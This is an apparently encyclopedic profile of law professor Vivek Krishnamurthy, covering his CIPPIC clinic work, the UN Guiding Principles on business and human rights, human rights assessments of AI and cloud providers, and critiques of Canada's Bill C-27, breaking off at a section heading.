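# Vivek Krishnamurthy on AI, human rights and technology governance, at CIPPIC and the University of Colorado

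## Krishnamurthy's career, the CIPPIC clinic and the human rights duties of companies

Vivek Krishnamurthy is a law professor at the University of Colorado who studies how human rights law applies to technology companies, including those that build artificial intelligence (AI), rent out computing power or decide what people may post online. He directs the university's Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law and Policy Clinic (TLPC), where supervised law students work on real cases and policy projects. From 2019 to 2023 he ran a sister clinic, the Samuelson-Glushko Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC) at the University of Ottawa. He has also advised governments. His University of Colorado Law School faculty profile, *Vivek Krishnamurthy*, lists two appointments to a Canadian expert panel on online harms, in 2022 and 2026, and one in 2024 to Colorado's task force on the impact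 of AI.

Besides his work on AI, Krishnamurthy lists writing on encryption, spyware, vaccine passports, quantum technology and the law of the sea on his CV. Much of this work starts from the problem that human rights treaties bind states, yet a private company can expose a person's messages or silence their speech as effectively as a ministry can. The United Nations settled on a standard for that problem in 2011, a year after Krishnamurthy began practising in the field.

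### From Foley Hoag to Ottawa and Colorado

Krishnamurthy came to work on companies' human rights duties through international law. After degrees at Toronto and Oxford, where he was a Rhodes Scholar, he graduated from Yale Law School in 2008 and clerked for a year for Justice Morris Fish of the Supreme Court of Canada. In 2010 he joined the American law firm Foley Hoag, where he worked on international litigation and arbitration and in the firm's business and human rights practice, a field concerned with what companies owe the people their operations affect. He took an early interest in telecommunications, and in 2012 he spoke at the Internet Governance Forum in Baku on a plan for "rights-respecting telecoms".

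In 2014 Krishnamurthy moved to Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, first as an instructor and later as assistant director. He lists among his projects from those years a brief, written with Andrew Sellars, for two civil liberties groups in a Massachusetts criminal case. He also analysed police use of cell site emulators, devices that imitate a phone mast, and in 2017 advised a start-up that sold predictive software to law enforcement, to help it design privacy into the product. At the end of this period, he and four colleagues wrote a 2018 Harvard report on AI and human rights. He then returned to Foley Hoag as counsel for a year before leaving for Ottawa.

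Alongside these jobs he served on the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members are technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics. GNI arranges independent assessments of how well its member companies protect their users' privacy and free expression. The companies have a large say in running it. GNI's *Board of Directors (2017 – 2020)* lists ten seats for companies, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft, five for civil society, two each for academics and investors, one alternating seat and an independent chair.

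Krishnamurthy sat on that board for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center from 2016 until August 2018. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Vivek Krishnamurthy Joins GNI's Academic Constituency* (2020), he rejoined GNI as an independent academic member in November 2020. He served on the board again from 2022 to 2024. His main contribution may have come between his two terms. In an earlier version of his *Curriculum Vitae*, he describes developing a new framework for the assessments after GNI admitted device makers and telephone network operators, whose businesses differ a good deal from a search engine's. He thus helped set the terms for judging companies that partly govern GNI. The work gave him a close view of how corporate commitments operate in practice, but it also tied him to the industry, which is relevant to his arguments about what companies should do.

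Ottawa hired him in 2019 and gave him tenure in 2023. He left for Colorado the same year.

### How CIPPIC works

The law professor Michael Geist started CIPPIC in 2003. According to CIPPIC's *About Us*, a judge ordered that proceeds from a class action against Amazon go to the University of Ottawa to found a public-interest technology law clinic, and an Ontario government programme matched the sum. Pamela Samuelson and Robert Glushko, a married couple who teach at the University of California, Berkeley, made a first large gift in 2007. Other North American clinics carry their names too, including the one in Colorado.

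A second gift from the couple, of $1 million over five years, created the post that brought Krishnamurthy to Canada. According to the University of Ottawa's *The Samuelson-Glushko Professor of Law*, whoever holds the professorship also directs the clinic. Krishnamurthy was its first holder, so his two Ottawa titles describe a single job, half scholarship and half running a small legal practice staffed largely by students. Bassem Awad, the current director, also holds the professorship.

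According to the University of Ottawa, 20 to 30 students work with the clinic each year as volunteers, research assistants and summer students. Some law graduates also do their articling there, the apprenticeship before admission to a Canadian bar. When choosing projects, the staff consider whether a matter suits students and fits the clinic's mandate, expertise and resources. The mandate is to speak for the public interest before legislatures, courts, regulators and companies, to represent clients for free, and to educate the public.

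CIPPIC's reports present their authors' own views, as with the three on Canadian bills that Krishnamurthy wrote with students in 2023. Its submissions may present the views of others. In 2020, he helped prepare comments on AI regulation for Canada's privacy commissioner on behalf of 25 privacy researchers, in collaboration with the Colorado clinic he would later direct. Some of CIPPIC's work never becomes a public argument. From 2021 to 2023, it advised an organisation of survivors of Canada's residential schools, the boarding schools for Indigenous children, on how to obtain government records that could identify children who died there.

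### Three interventions at the Supreme Court of Canada

The clinic also goes to court as an intervener, an outsider whom the judges allow to argue a point that matters beyond the parties. It intervened in at least three Supreme Court cases decided during Krishnamurthy's directorship. The cases concerned an app's contract terms and the price of copying, which are closer to the clinic's traditional work, and none concerned AI.

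*Uber v. Heller* began when Heller, who delivered food for UberEats in Ontario, wanted to sue on behalf of himself and other drivers, claiming that they were employees. To get the work, he had clicked to accept a standard contract that required every dispute to go to arbitration in the Netherlands. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's decision, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), he earned 400 to 600 Canadian dollars a week before tax and expenses. Starting an arbitration would have cost him almost 15,000 US dollars, a fee the contract did not mention, plus any legal fees and travel.

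CIPPIC filed its written argument in October 2019. Courts can refuse to enforce a bargain that is so unfair as to be "unconscionable". The clinic proposed a two-step test for deciding when a clause in a standard contract is unconscionable because it denies access to justice. The driver won in June 2020 by eight judges to one. Seven of the eight found the clause unconscionable because the parties had unequal bargaining power and the bargain unduly favoured the stronger side. The eighth, Justice Russell Brown, thought this approach too loose and held that a contract that shuts people out of any dispute process is contrary to public policy. Justice Suzanne Côté, dissenting, would have held Heller to the agreement.

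It is hard to say how much of this was due to the clinic. Ontario's Court of Appeal had already ruled for Heller, so CIPPIC was supporting an existing ruling against Uber's appeal. CIPPIC's *Supreme Court Rules in Favour of Contractual Fairness and Access to Justice* (2020) traces the majority's test to an earlier opinion by Justice Rosalie Abella in a case against Facebook. The clinic's emphasis on access to justice is arguably closer to the reasoning of Justice Brown, who wrote alone, than to the majority's.

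The second case, *York University v. Access Copyright*, was a more awkward success. Access Copyright collects royalties for authors and publishers. Until 2010 York had a licence from it, which by then cost $3.38 a year per full-time student plus ten cents per course-pack page. When renewal talks stalled, the federal Copyright Board set an interim tariff, which York paid for some months and then stopped paying. York argued that the tariff did not bind it and that much of its copying was "fair dealing", which the law permits without payment for purposes such as research and education. The Federal Court ruled against York on both points. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed with York on the tariff but not on fair dealing.

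CIPPIC intervened on fair dealing, arguing that when a university copies material for its students, a court should consider what the students want it for. In July 2021 the judges unanimously held that York did not have to pay the tariff. They declined to rule on fair dealing because only the authors and publishers who owned the copyrights could have sued for infringement, and they were not in the case (Supreme Court of Canada, *York University v. Canadian Copyright Licensing Agency (Access Copyright)*, 2021). But the court also criticised the lower courts' reasoning, partly for ignoring the students' perspective, in a passage quoted in CIPPIC's *Supreme Court of Canada Issues Decision in York University v Access Copyright* (2021). Those remarks favour the clinic's position but do not decide the point.

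CIPPIC's clearest win came in the 2022 case between SOCAN, which collects royalties for composers and music publishers, and the Entertainment Software Association. A 2012 amendment had clarified that communicating a work to the public includes "making it available" online. SOCAN took this to mean that a streaming service owes one royalty when it uploads a song and another when somebody plays it, and the Copyright Board agreed. CIPPIC argued for a single payment, relying on technological neutrality, the principle that the law should not make people pay more for a work merely because it is delivered by newer technology. The Supreme Court took the same view in July 2022, treating the upload and the stream as one continuous act. "What matters is what the user receives, not how the user receives it," Justice Malcolm Rowe wrote in the court's 2022 judgment, *Society of Composers, Authors and Music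 Publishers of Canada v. Entertainment Software Association*. Here too, the Federal Court of Appeal had already reached the same conclusion.

The clinic, rather than Krishnamurthy personally, took part in these cases. CIPPIC says its general counsel, David Fewer, and Professor Marina Pavlović acted in *Uber*. *SCC clarifies royalty requirements for on-demand downloading and streaming platforms* (Macnab, 2022) identifies Fewer as the clinic's lawyer in the SOCAN case. Krishnamurthy joined the Ontario bar only in 2022, and his own list of court briefs includes only American ones. His visible role in *Uber* was moderating a university panel about the hearing.

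### The UN Guiding Principles

Heller's complaint was essentially that he had nowhere affordable to take his grievance against a company. The same concern recurs throughout the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), the standard on which Krishnamurthy bases his work on companies.

John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, wrote the principles as a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, after six years of research and 47 consultations and expert meetings. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. The 31 principles fall into three groups. States have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to them and dealing with any harm that occurs. Victims must have access to a remedy, through the courts or otherwise.

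The choice of "duty" for states and "responsibility" for companies is deliberate. A state's duty comes from treaties it has ratified, and it is a duty of conduct. A state does not automatically answer for every abuse by a private firm, but it can be in breach if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress such abuse. A company's responsibility is an expectation rather than a treaty obligation, and it applies to every business, whatever its size. It holds even where the local government ignores its own obligations, so obeying local law is not always enough.

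The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014) gives the example of a company that provides customers' information to a state, which then uses it to track down and punish dissidents. Suppose the company runs a messaging app, and the police jail a journalist after reading messages the company handed over. The police caused the imprisonment, and the company contributed to it. If the app runs on servers rented from a second firm, which handed over nothing and did not encourage the disclosure, that firm may still be "directly linked" to the harm, because its service carried the messages and the app company is its customer. If the app company had instead chosen on its own to publish the journalist's private messages, it would have caused a harm to privacy by itself.

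What each firm should do depends on where it falls:

- A company that causes a harm should stop it.
- A company that contributes should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongdoer's behaviour, to reduce whatever harm remains.
- A company that is only directly linked faces a less definite demand. It should use what leverage it has and try to gain more, perhaps by acting with other firms. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after asking whether leaving would itself hurt people.

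The same distinction applies to remedies. Under the principles, a company should provide or cooperate in a remedy for harm it caused or contributed to, but need not do so if it is merely linked to the harm. The server firm's duty therefore depends on whether it contributed. If it knew what the app company was doing and kept renting to it, the journalist's lawyers could argue that it had. Technology companies face this question more than most because they often supply tools that others misuse.

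To find out which position it is in, a company has to carry out what the principles call "human rights due diligence". It assesses the actual and possible effects of its business on people's rights, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked and tells people outside the company how it is dealing with the problem. Before entering the country, the messaging app's maker would ask what data the police could demand, and would talk to journalists there or, if that was too dangerous, to independent experts. It might then decide to store less data. It would have to ask again after a change of government or a redesign of the product, because due diligence is supposed to continue for as long as the business does.

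Due diligence under the principles has to include risks to other people, whereas ordinary corporate risk management deals with risks to the company. A company may calculate that a journalist's jailing will cost it little, but it must still consider the risk to the journalist. A firm with thousands of suppliers or customers may start where severe harm is most likely. A small firm may use simpler procedures, but if its product can do grave damage, its efforts must match that damage. Due diligence does not make a company immune from lawsuits.

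The main weakness of the Guiding Principles is enforcement. They are not a treaty and create no new obligations in international law. The United Nations still objects to calling them "voluntary", arguing that national laws and commercial contracts often include parts of the standard and that companies that ignore it risk their reputations. A law or contract can compel a company to act, but reputational pressure works only if outsiders learn what the company did and customers or investors care. In a country without such a law, the journalist in the example could have a sound complaint under the principles but be unable to take it to court.

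## What human rights law asks of companies that build AI, host computing and moderate speech

A company that accepts the Guiding Principles still has to work out which rights its software affects, and whose. Krishnamurthy has worked on that problem for AI developers, cloud computing firms and social media platforms, mostly by reasoning from published cases. His best-known attempt is a study he wrote at Harvard with Filippo Raso, Hannah Hilligoss, Christopher Bavitz and Levin Kim. He puts his share of the work at 30 per cent. The Canadian foreign ministry helped fund the study.

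### Comparing AI with what it replaces

Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights*, started from the fact that AI enters institutions that already treat some people badly. Courts, for example, were jailing the wrong people long before they had software to advise them. Anyone who forgets this will blame AI for injustices, or credit it with successes, that existed before it.

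They first described how an institution affected people's rights before AI arrived, including whether anyone could get a mistake corrected. Then they looked at what AI changed. If the institution's record improved, they counted AI's effect as positive, even if much harm remained.

They applied this to six uses of AI: risk scores for criminal defendants, credit scores, medical diagnosis, content moderation, hiring and essay marking. For each use, they picked the most affected rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the two treaties that built on it, then rated the effect on each right as positive, negative or indeterminate. They acknowledged that the choice of rights was subjective. They gave privacy little space because nearly all the systems harmed it in the same way, by consuming large amounts of personal data.

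The technical parts of the study describe the software of 2018 and are now out of date, though its method has dated less. AI can now do some of what the study considered beyond it, such as judging whether an essay's argument is sound.

### Risk scores in the criminal courts

Judges who decide on bail, sentence or parole have to guess whether a person will offend again. From the 1920s, statisticians tried to improve these guesses by finding traits that reoffenders shared, and officials later used questionnaires to turn such traits into a score. Raso and colleagues thought this baseline was mixed. The scores limited judges, who had previously held almost complete discretion. But two officials could score the same person differently, and the data were flawed because the people courts thought most dangerous were in prison, where they had no chance to reoffend.

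Newer tools read government databases directly, and some use machine learning to adjust the weight they give each factor. The best evidence for them came from a study of bail in New York City, in which researchers calculated that an algorithm could cut the number of people held before trial by 40 per cent without increasing crime, or cut crime by 25 per cent while holding the same number. Fewer Black and Hispanic people would be in jail. But this was a proof of concept, and no court had released anyone based on it.

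The evidence against such tools came from COMPAS, a commercial product that some American courts used. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that its predictions were right about as often for Black defendants (63 per cent) as for white ones (59 per cent). Yet among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 45 per cent of the Black defendants as high-risk and only 23 per cent of the white ones. Both findings can hold because a tool can wrongly predict that someone will reoffend or wrongly predict that they won't, and two groups with similar overall error rates can differ greatly in how often each mistake occurs.

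Other researchers disputed ProPublica's methods. Soon afterwards, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no score can meet several reasonable definitions of fairness at once unless it predicts perfectly. A court that buys a risk tool is therefore choosing, perhaps unknowingly, which kind of unfairness to accept.

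The tool can protect one defendant's right to liberty and damage another's. Suppose that neither of two defendants, a man and a woman, would reoffend. The tool correctly rates the man as low-risk, and he is released, although a cautious judge would have held him. It wrongly rates the woman as high-risk, and she stays in jail, although the same judge might have released her.

Raso and colleagues expected low-risk defendants as a group to gain, but could not tell whether the effect on equality would be positive or negative. They expected harm to the right to a fair hearing, because companies protect their code as a trade secret and a defendant can hardly contest a score that nobody will explain. Krishnamurthy told Harvard Law School that he had not expected to find winners and losers in all six cases, "often on the same right".

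Comparing AI with what came before it is a fair way to judge the software, but it does little for the woman in jail. Rights belong to individuals, so her complaint is just as strong even though the court now detains fewer people by mistake. The two-step method measures how AI has changed an institution's record, but not whether that record is good enough, and a company could easily present an improved record as a clean one.

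### Removing posts

Before automation, platforms relied mainly on users to flag offensive posts, which employees judged against internal rules. The results were inconsistent. Facebook took down pictures of women breastfeeding and the famous Vietnam War photograph of a girl burned by napalm, then gave way to public pressure in both cases. It let a US congressman write that radicalised Muslims should be hunted or killed, but stopped Black Lives Matter activists from posting that all white people are racist. It did not announce a system for appealing against removals until April 2018.

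The software of the time made more mistakes than the employees. A program trained to find racist speech could not recognise violent content, and one that worked on blog posts might fail on tweets. Raso and colleagues therefore expected fully automatic removal to harm free expression by deleting posts that broke no rule. But software was already good at finding child abuse images and some terrorist material. It could also spare human reviewers work that gave many of them depression or post-traumatic stress.

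They rated the effect on discrimination as indeterminate, because a program might either avoid the reviewers' biases or copy them. The same filter might shield a Muslim user from threats and also delete an activist's post about racism because of the words in it.

Content moderation is also the area where human rights law's requirements for companies are least clear. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict speech by law where this is necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals. The drafters had governments in mind, whereas a platform doesn't pass laws and isn't responsible for public order. If Facebook had applied the article to the breastfeeding pictures, it could have justified either removing them to protect morals or restoring them to respect freedom of expression.

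The law gives firmer guidance on procedure. A platform can publish its rules, apply them consistently and hear appeals without first deciding what counts as morals. Raso and colleagues wanted human rights law to shape the process as well as the rules, but they conceded in a footnote that, without government policy, companies will choose which rights, and whose, come first.

That is a large concession, and the industry's own commitments support it. Members of the Global Network Initiative promise due diligence on privacy and free expression, but not on equality, work or health, which recur throughout the six cases.

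### Limits of a desk study

Of the other four uses, medical diagnosis fared best. In one test, software identified cancerous skin lesions 72 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for dermatologists. Essay-marking programs could give pupils feedback when teachers had no time to, although some programs gave near-perfect marks to computer-generated nonsense. New credit scores could open lending to people with little borrowing history, but might also penalise them for whom they associate with. Hiring software could copy the prejudices in old performance reviews.

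The authors worked from published material and drew "reasonable inferences" about likely effects. Many of the systems were proprietary. Some of the figures came from companies selling the systems, such as the credit-scoring firm Lenddo, which claimed to have raised approvals by 15 per cent while cutting defaults by 12 per cent.

A study of this kind can show who might be hurt and how, but not how many people a court wrongly jailed or a bank wrongly refused, or whether the gains outweigh the losses. Answering those questions would require court records or the companies' own data.

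### Human rights or AI ethics

In 2018 much of the debate about AI's harms focused on ethics. The main professional body for electrical engineers had published a long treatise on "ethically aligned" design, and the national AI papers of France and India barely mentioned human rights. Raso and colleagues replied that human rights law already supplied norms that states had agreed on, a common vocabulary, and institutions that had spent decades interpreting both. Krishnamurthy, Hilligoss and Raso made the same argument in an essay quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *It's not enough for AI to be "ethical"*. They wanted AI to be ethical as well, but gave human rights "pride of place among the navigational aids".

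The argument is strong on the content of the standards. A company that sells risk scores to courts can leave fair hearings out of its own code of ethics, but it cannot change the Universal Declaration. Human rights standards have much less of an advantage on enforcement, since the Guiding Principles do not bind companies either.

The guidance is also less detailed on economic and social rights, which states promise to fulfil gradually as resources allow. If a firm's software puts a thousand clerks out of work, the state has a duty to protect the right to work, but Raso and colleagues could not say what the firm should do. They looked at a United Nations committee's advice on business and these rights, and every example in it concerned a state's failure to regulate.

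Remedies are another weak point. Raso and colleagues imagined a loan applicant whom seven lenders refuse and three accept. Some of the seven use a discriminatory algorithm, but the applicant may never suspect it, and proving it could cost more than the claim is worth. They concluded that due diligence is a necessary minimum, and that elected governments have to decide who should bear such losses.

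Krishnamurthy returned to the subject in two book chapters in 2021. "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights: A Contested Relationship" appeared in a collection for practising lawyers. "AI and Human Rights Law" appeared in Martin-Bariteau and Scassa's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada*, where each chapter begins with the main challenges in its field and ends with the gaps in the law.

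### When a cloud provider answers for its customers

Courts and small AI developers are unlikely to own the computers they need. In *With Great (Computing) Power Comes Great (Human Rights) Responsibility*, Krishnamurthy (2022) examined the companies that rent them out. He left aside finished online software such as Gmail, which other scholars had covered, and concentrated on two services that businesses buy. One is raw computing power and storage, on which customers run whatever they like. The other adds ready-made tools, such as speech transcription and face recognition, which customers can combine into their own products. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell both.

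He worked from three cases. LEO Technologies, a Californian company, used Amazon's tools to build Verus, which turns prisoners' phone calls into searchable text. By January 2022, Verus had transcribed more than 107 million conversations. Prisons can use it to look for gang activity, but journalists reported that an Alabama prison used it to look for evidence that would help it defend a lawsuit over its conditions.

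The second case was Clearview AI, a small firm that copied over 10 billion pictures of faces from social media to build a recognition system for police. Krishnamurthy inferred that it must have rented the computing power, though the public evidence showed only that it had used Amazon for some storage.

The third was Google's decision to build a data centre in Saudi Arabia, where the government could more easily access the data stored there. Snapchat, which is very popular in the Middle East, was to be a customer, and its owner said it would keep only public content there. Outsiders might never have learned of the arrangement if Google had not advertised it. Krishnamurthy disclosed in the article that he had taken part in advocacy over the data centre as CIPPIC's director.

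Krishnamurthy then asked whether Amazon had contributed to what happened to the prisoners or was only linked to it. Ruggie, the author of the Guiding Principles, later described a continuum between the two. A company is closer to contributing if it enabled or encouraged the harm, if it knew or should have known about it, and if it did little in response.

Krishnamurthy emphasised how specific the service is. A firm that sells a tool for transcribing and analysing calls has more reason to foresee eavesdropping than one that rents out bare servers and may have little idea what runs on them. The first firm is therefore more likely, other things being equal, to be contributing. He did not reach a verdict on Amazon, but the company had endorsed LEO as one of just 35 partners worldwide for public safety and disaster work, which would make it hard for Amazon to claim ignorance.

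A provider's responsibilities depend on what it sells. A seller of ready-made tools should assess the risks of each tool, both alone and in combination with others, and consider limiting face recognition to vetted customers in countries that respect the rule of law. A seller of raw computing power should focus mainly on the country where it plans to build.

Both should also pay attention to their customers. Krishnamurthy suggested that providers borrow from the "know your customer" rules that banks follow against financial crime. He did not expect them to investigate every account, only to look harder at customers whose country, industry, volume of use or choice of tools suggests danger. Software might help spot suspicious patterns of use. A provider that finds abuse has leverage because switching providers is expensive. LEO, for example, would have to rewrite much of Verus to move it to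 a competitor. A provider could therefore put human rights conditions into its standard contracts, including a requirement that customers do their own due diligence.

These proposals are sensible but untested. A provider that watches its customers for signs of abuse is itself conducting surveillance, and an exiled opposition group might trigger the same alerts as a secret police force. Krishnamurthy left it to later research to determine whether automated detection is feasible and who owes a remedy.

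The Carnegie Endowment's *Restricting Exports of Cloud Services to Human Rights Violators* (2022) was more pessimistic. It said there was no clear way to assess how cloud customers might abuse people's rights or to prevent such abuse, and predicted serious resistance from providers if governments tried to impose restrictions. In his own search, Krishnamurthy found some published human rights assessments by Google and Microsoft but none by Amazon. He found no sign that any of the three companies screened customers for such risks.

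### The claim to be neutral

A cloud provider can easily reply that it only rents out machines and isn't responsible for what customers do with them. Social media companies were already making the same defence when *The Myth of Platform Neutrality* (Chander and Krishnamurthy, 2018) attacked it. Anupam Chander is a law professor at Georgetown who had received a Google research award for related work.

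Chander and Krishnamurthy began with the scholar Langdon Winner, who had argued in 1986 that societies settle some disputes through physical things such as concrete and wires, as well as through politics. They added Silicon Valley's algorithms, data structures and policies to his list. They traced the platforms' attitude to a belief common among engineers that a tool is neither good nor bad, and that any misuse is the fault of the public or bad governments. Journalists who had interviewed 51 current and former Facebook employees reported that neutrality was almost a religious tenet at the company.

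Under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility for harm depends largely on whether that belief is true. A company that merely carried other people's words could say it was at most linked to the harm they caused, whereas one that decides which posts people see first can contribute to harm through those choices.

The law should not force platforms to be neutral. In *Toward a Clearer Conversation About Platform Liability*, Keller warned against protecting platforms from lawsuits only if they are neutral enough. Such a test is very hard to apply to anything but basic infrastructure, and it could deter platforms from removing harmful material. Her warning fits well with Chander and Krishnamurthy's argument that no platform is neutral. If they are right, the test would reward platforms for pretending to be neutral.

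In *Platform Federalism*, Monteiro (2026) also rejects neutrality, and criticizes the usual alternative of making platforms more responsible through rules on procedure and reporting. Monteiro argues that those rules govern how platforms use their power but let them keep it. Monteiro is writing about American platform law, but the criticism applies to human rights due diligence too. A platform could consult experts, publish its findings and hear every appeal, and still decide alone what its users may say. Monteiro would give users collective power over such decisions, whereas Raso and colleagues looked mainly to governments.

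## Reviews of Canadian bills on AI, privacy and online content

Raso and colleagues left elected governments to decide who should bear the losses that AI causes. Krishnamurthy had a chance to advise one such government in Ottawa, where he and CIPPIC's junior lawyers and students reviewed federal proposals on online content, privacy and AI between 2021 and 2023. They used much the same method each time, comparing the Canadian text with the laws of similar countries and the rights at stake, then listing what was missing or went too far. The method is quick and needs no data, which suits a small clinic working to a parliamentary timetable, but the result depends a good deal on which foreign laws the reviewers pick.

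### AIDA beside the European Union's AI Act

The government introduced Bill C-27, which had three parts, on 16 June 2022. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced a privacy law more than 20 years old. A second act would have created a tribunal to review the privacy commissioner's decisions. The third part was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Under AIDA, companies would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and bias from "high-impact" AI systems, or face fines.

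CIPPIC advised on AI in its 2020 comments for 25 privacy researchers. It later reviewed AIDA in *Planned Obsolescence* (Liauw and Krishnamurthy, 2023). CIPPIC (2023) describes Melissa Liauw, then a law student at the clinic, as the main author, with Krishnamurthy assisting.

They compared AIDA with the draft AI Act that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The European draft sorted AI by risk. It banned some uses, put heavy duties on high-risk systems, required some transparency for lower-risk ones and encouraged voluntary codes for the rest.

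The two texts differed first in scope. The European draft covered public bodies as well as companies, with exceptions for military systems and some international police work, while AIDA covered only private companies. Liauw and Krishnamurthy wanted AIDA to cover the federal government too, citing the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, which had secretly used Clearview AI's face recognition. A 2019 government directive on automated decisions had not prevented this, and any later government could repeal the directive without asking Parliament.

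The example shows that police misuse AI, but it is weaker evidence for extending AIDA. The privacy commissioner had found that the RCMP broke the Privacy Act, so a statute already applied and the police ignored it. A second statute would have helped only if it added a new requirement, such as a compulsory risk assessment before the police used the software.

Liauw and Krishnamurthy counted 44 defined terms in the European draft and nine in AIDA. More definitions don't necessarily mean more protection, since a law can define a term in order to exempt what it covers. By far the most important definition missing from AIDA was that of "high-impact system". Most of the bill's duties applied only to these systems, but it left the term to be defined in later regulations.

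The innovation ministry defended this in March 2023, arguing that regulations would allow precision, fit with foreign rules and keep up with the technology, without unduly burdening the AI industry. Liauw and Krishnamurthy replied that a definition in the Act would make it easier to fit with European law. They argued that without one, companies could not tell whether the Act covered them, and a small business might have to consult three separate documents to find out. They proposed defining "high-impact" as having a high or substantial impact on Canadians' rights, with criteria in the Act for judging that impact.

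Their wording is nearly circular. A firm selling software that ranks job applicants would learn little from it about whether the law applied, and would have to rely mostly on the criteria. But they were right that the bill itself should specify which AI it would regulate, because Parliament was voting on it without knowing.

Their third complaint was that AIDA gave enforcement to the innovation minister, who could delegate it to a commissioner drawn from the minister's own department. That department also promotes investment and trade, so it would have been regulating an industry it was trying to expand. Liauw and Krishnamurthy wanted an independent regulator like the privacy commissioner, who reports to Parliament. They cited OECD advice that regulators should operate at arm's length from government.

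They also called independence the European model, but their own account hardly supports that. The proposed European AI board was made up of officials from the Commission and the member states and could only advise, while each state chose its own enforcement authority. The OECD's advice and Canada's existing commissioners are better arguments for independence.

Liauw and Krishnamurthy acknowledged the European draft's faults. Human Rights Watch had criticised its weak protection for people who depend on social security. Companies could comply by meeting technical standards that nobody had yet written, and nobody knew how to test whether an AI system met them. Other critics thought the draft was too prescriptive for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and that AIDA's looser wording was more adaptable.

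From this they concluded that if the European draft was flawed and AIDA fell short of it, Canada must be doing even worse. That follows for enforcement or government use, where AIDA had less of what a good law needs, but not where the criticism of the European draft was that it had too much detail.

CIPPIC repeated the demands about government use and independence after Krishnamurthy left. CIPPIC's *The Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2024) also asked for a ban on AI systems with unacceptable risks and for the law to recognise harm to groups as well as individuals.

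### Children's data

The clinic's companion report, *Every Child Left Behind* (Hua and Krishnamurthy, 2023), dealt with the privacy half of the bill. Hua and Krishnamurthy acknowledged that the CPPA would improve on the old law. The Act treated all personal information about minors as sensitive, which meant stricter handling, and gave minors a stronger right than adults to have their data deleted. But it didn't define "minor" or explain how to tell whether a child was capable of consenting, so companies would have had to decide for themselves when a parent and a teenager disagreed.

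Krishnamurthy and another student, George Hua, compared the bill with Britain's Age-Appropriate Design Code, in effect since 2020, and a Californian law modelled on it. They recommended taking three things from both.

- Companies would have to put the best interests of the child ahead of their commercial interests when designing a service.
- Services that children were likely to use would start with the highest privacy settings, with location tracking off and no optional use of data to personalise what a child sees.
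- Companies would have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written weighing of the risks to the people concerned, before using children's data.

Krishnamurthy, by then teaching in Colorado, took these proposals to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 26 October 2023 (*Evidence*, 2023). He told MPs that people can easily lose a privacy right through a default setting that waives it. Hua and Krishnamurthy had cited the example of Nexopia, once Canada's largest social network for young people, which made every user's profile visible to all by default until the privacy commissioner investigated and recommended a change.

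The CPPA required something like an impact assessment only when a company used data without consent because it claimed a "legitimate interest". Hua and Krishnamurthy reasoned that this requirement would never apply to children's data, which is sensitive and would always need express consent. Krishnamurthy was less categorical before the committee, warning that companies might use the exceptions to consent for minors' data too. On either reading, a game maker that persuaded a parent to click "I agree" would not have had to do an assessment.

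Krishnamurthy expected some MPs to worry that children's privacy was a matter for the provinces, which set the age of majority. He and Hua answered that the federal government already uses its power over trade to regulate toys and children's sleepwear, and sets a national minimum age of 18 for buying tobacco, which many provinces have raised. Their argument treated the privacy bill as a kind of product safety law, so an app that collects a child's location could fall under the same power as a dangerous toy.

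In September 2023, a month before the hearing, a federal judge blocked the Californian law, one of the foreign models for the proposals, finding that it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech. Canadian courts apply a different test, so the ruling did not make the proposals unworkable in Canada. But California was no longer an example of such a law working in practice.

### Amend the bill or start again

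When an MP asked Krishnamurthy about his article on cloud computing, he used it to explain why the two halves of Bill C-27 belonged together. He said that small companies with few lawyers could now rent powerful AI tools with a credit card, as the maker of the prison phone software had done. The CPPA would govern the data going into such systems, and AIDA would govern what companies did with them.

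Krishnamurthy was particularly worried about data that companies share for research. The CPPA would have let them do this without consent in some cases, as long as they told the privacy commissioner first. He pointed out that the research might consist of training an AI model, which can retain personal data and later repeat it to a user. He wanted companies to assess that risk in writing before sharing the data. He also warned that analysis can make harmless data sensitive. For example, a grocer can infer something about a shopper's health if they buy a lot of potato chips and little fresh fruit.

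When asked what would happen if the bill failed, he agreed that it was better than the existing law but said, "I'm not sure we should settle for a C+ bill." He thought amendments could raise it to an A+.

Brenda McPhail, a privacy researcher at McMaster University, went further on AI, telling the same hearing that AIDA was so fundamentally flawed that it needed a reset rather than a revision. Michael Geist, CIPPIC's founder, suggested shelving the AI part or studying it separately. The government had already promised changes without publishing the full text, so witnesses were commenting on a bill that was about to change. A government MP replied that there had been more than 300 consultations on AIDA.

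Krishnamurthy and McPhail disagreed less than their two remarks suggest. He graded Bill C-27 as a whole, while her remark was only about AIDA, and she also proposed amendments to the bill's privacy part. He thought AIDA had many weaknesses and wanted it to forbid some uses of AI and require developers of low-risk systems to show that the risk was low.

On AIDA, though, McPhail had the better case. The clinic's demands would have changed which bodies the Act covered, which systems it regulated and who enforced it, leaving little of the original design. The minister's attempt to repair the definition also showed how hard the Act would be to amend. His list of high-impact systems included search and social media algorithms, and Geist said he knew of no other country that treated these like AI in policing or health care. Amending the privacy part made more sense, because the witnesses could identify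 particular clauses and say what should replace them.

### The 2021 online harms proposal

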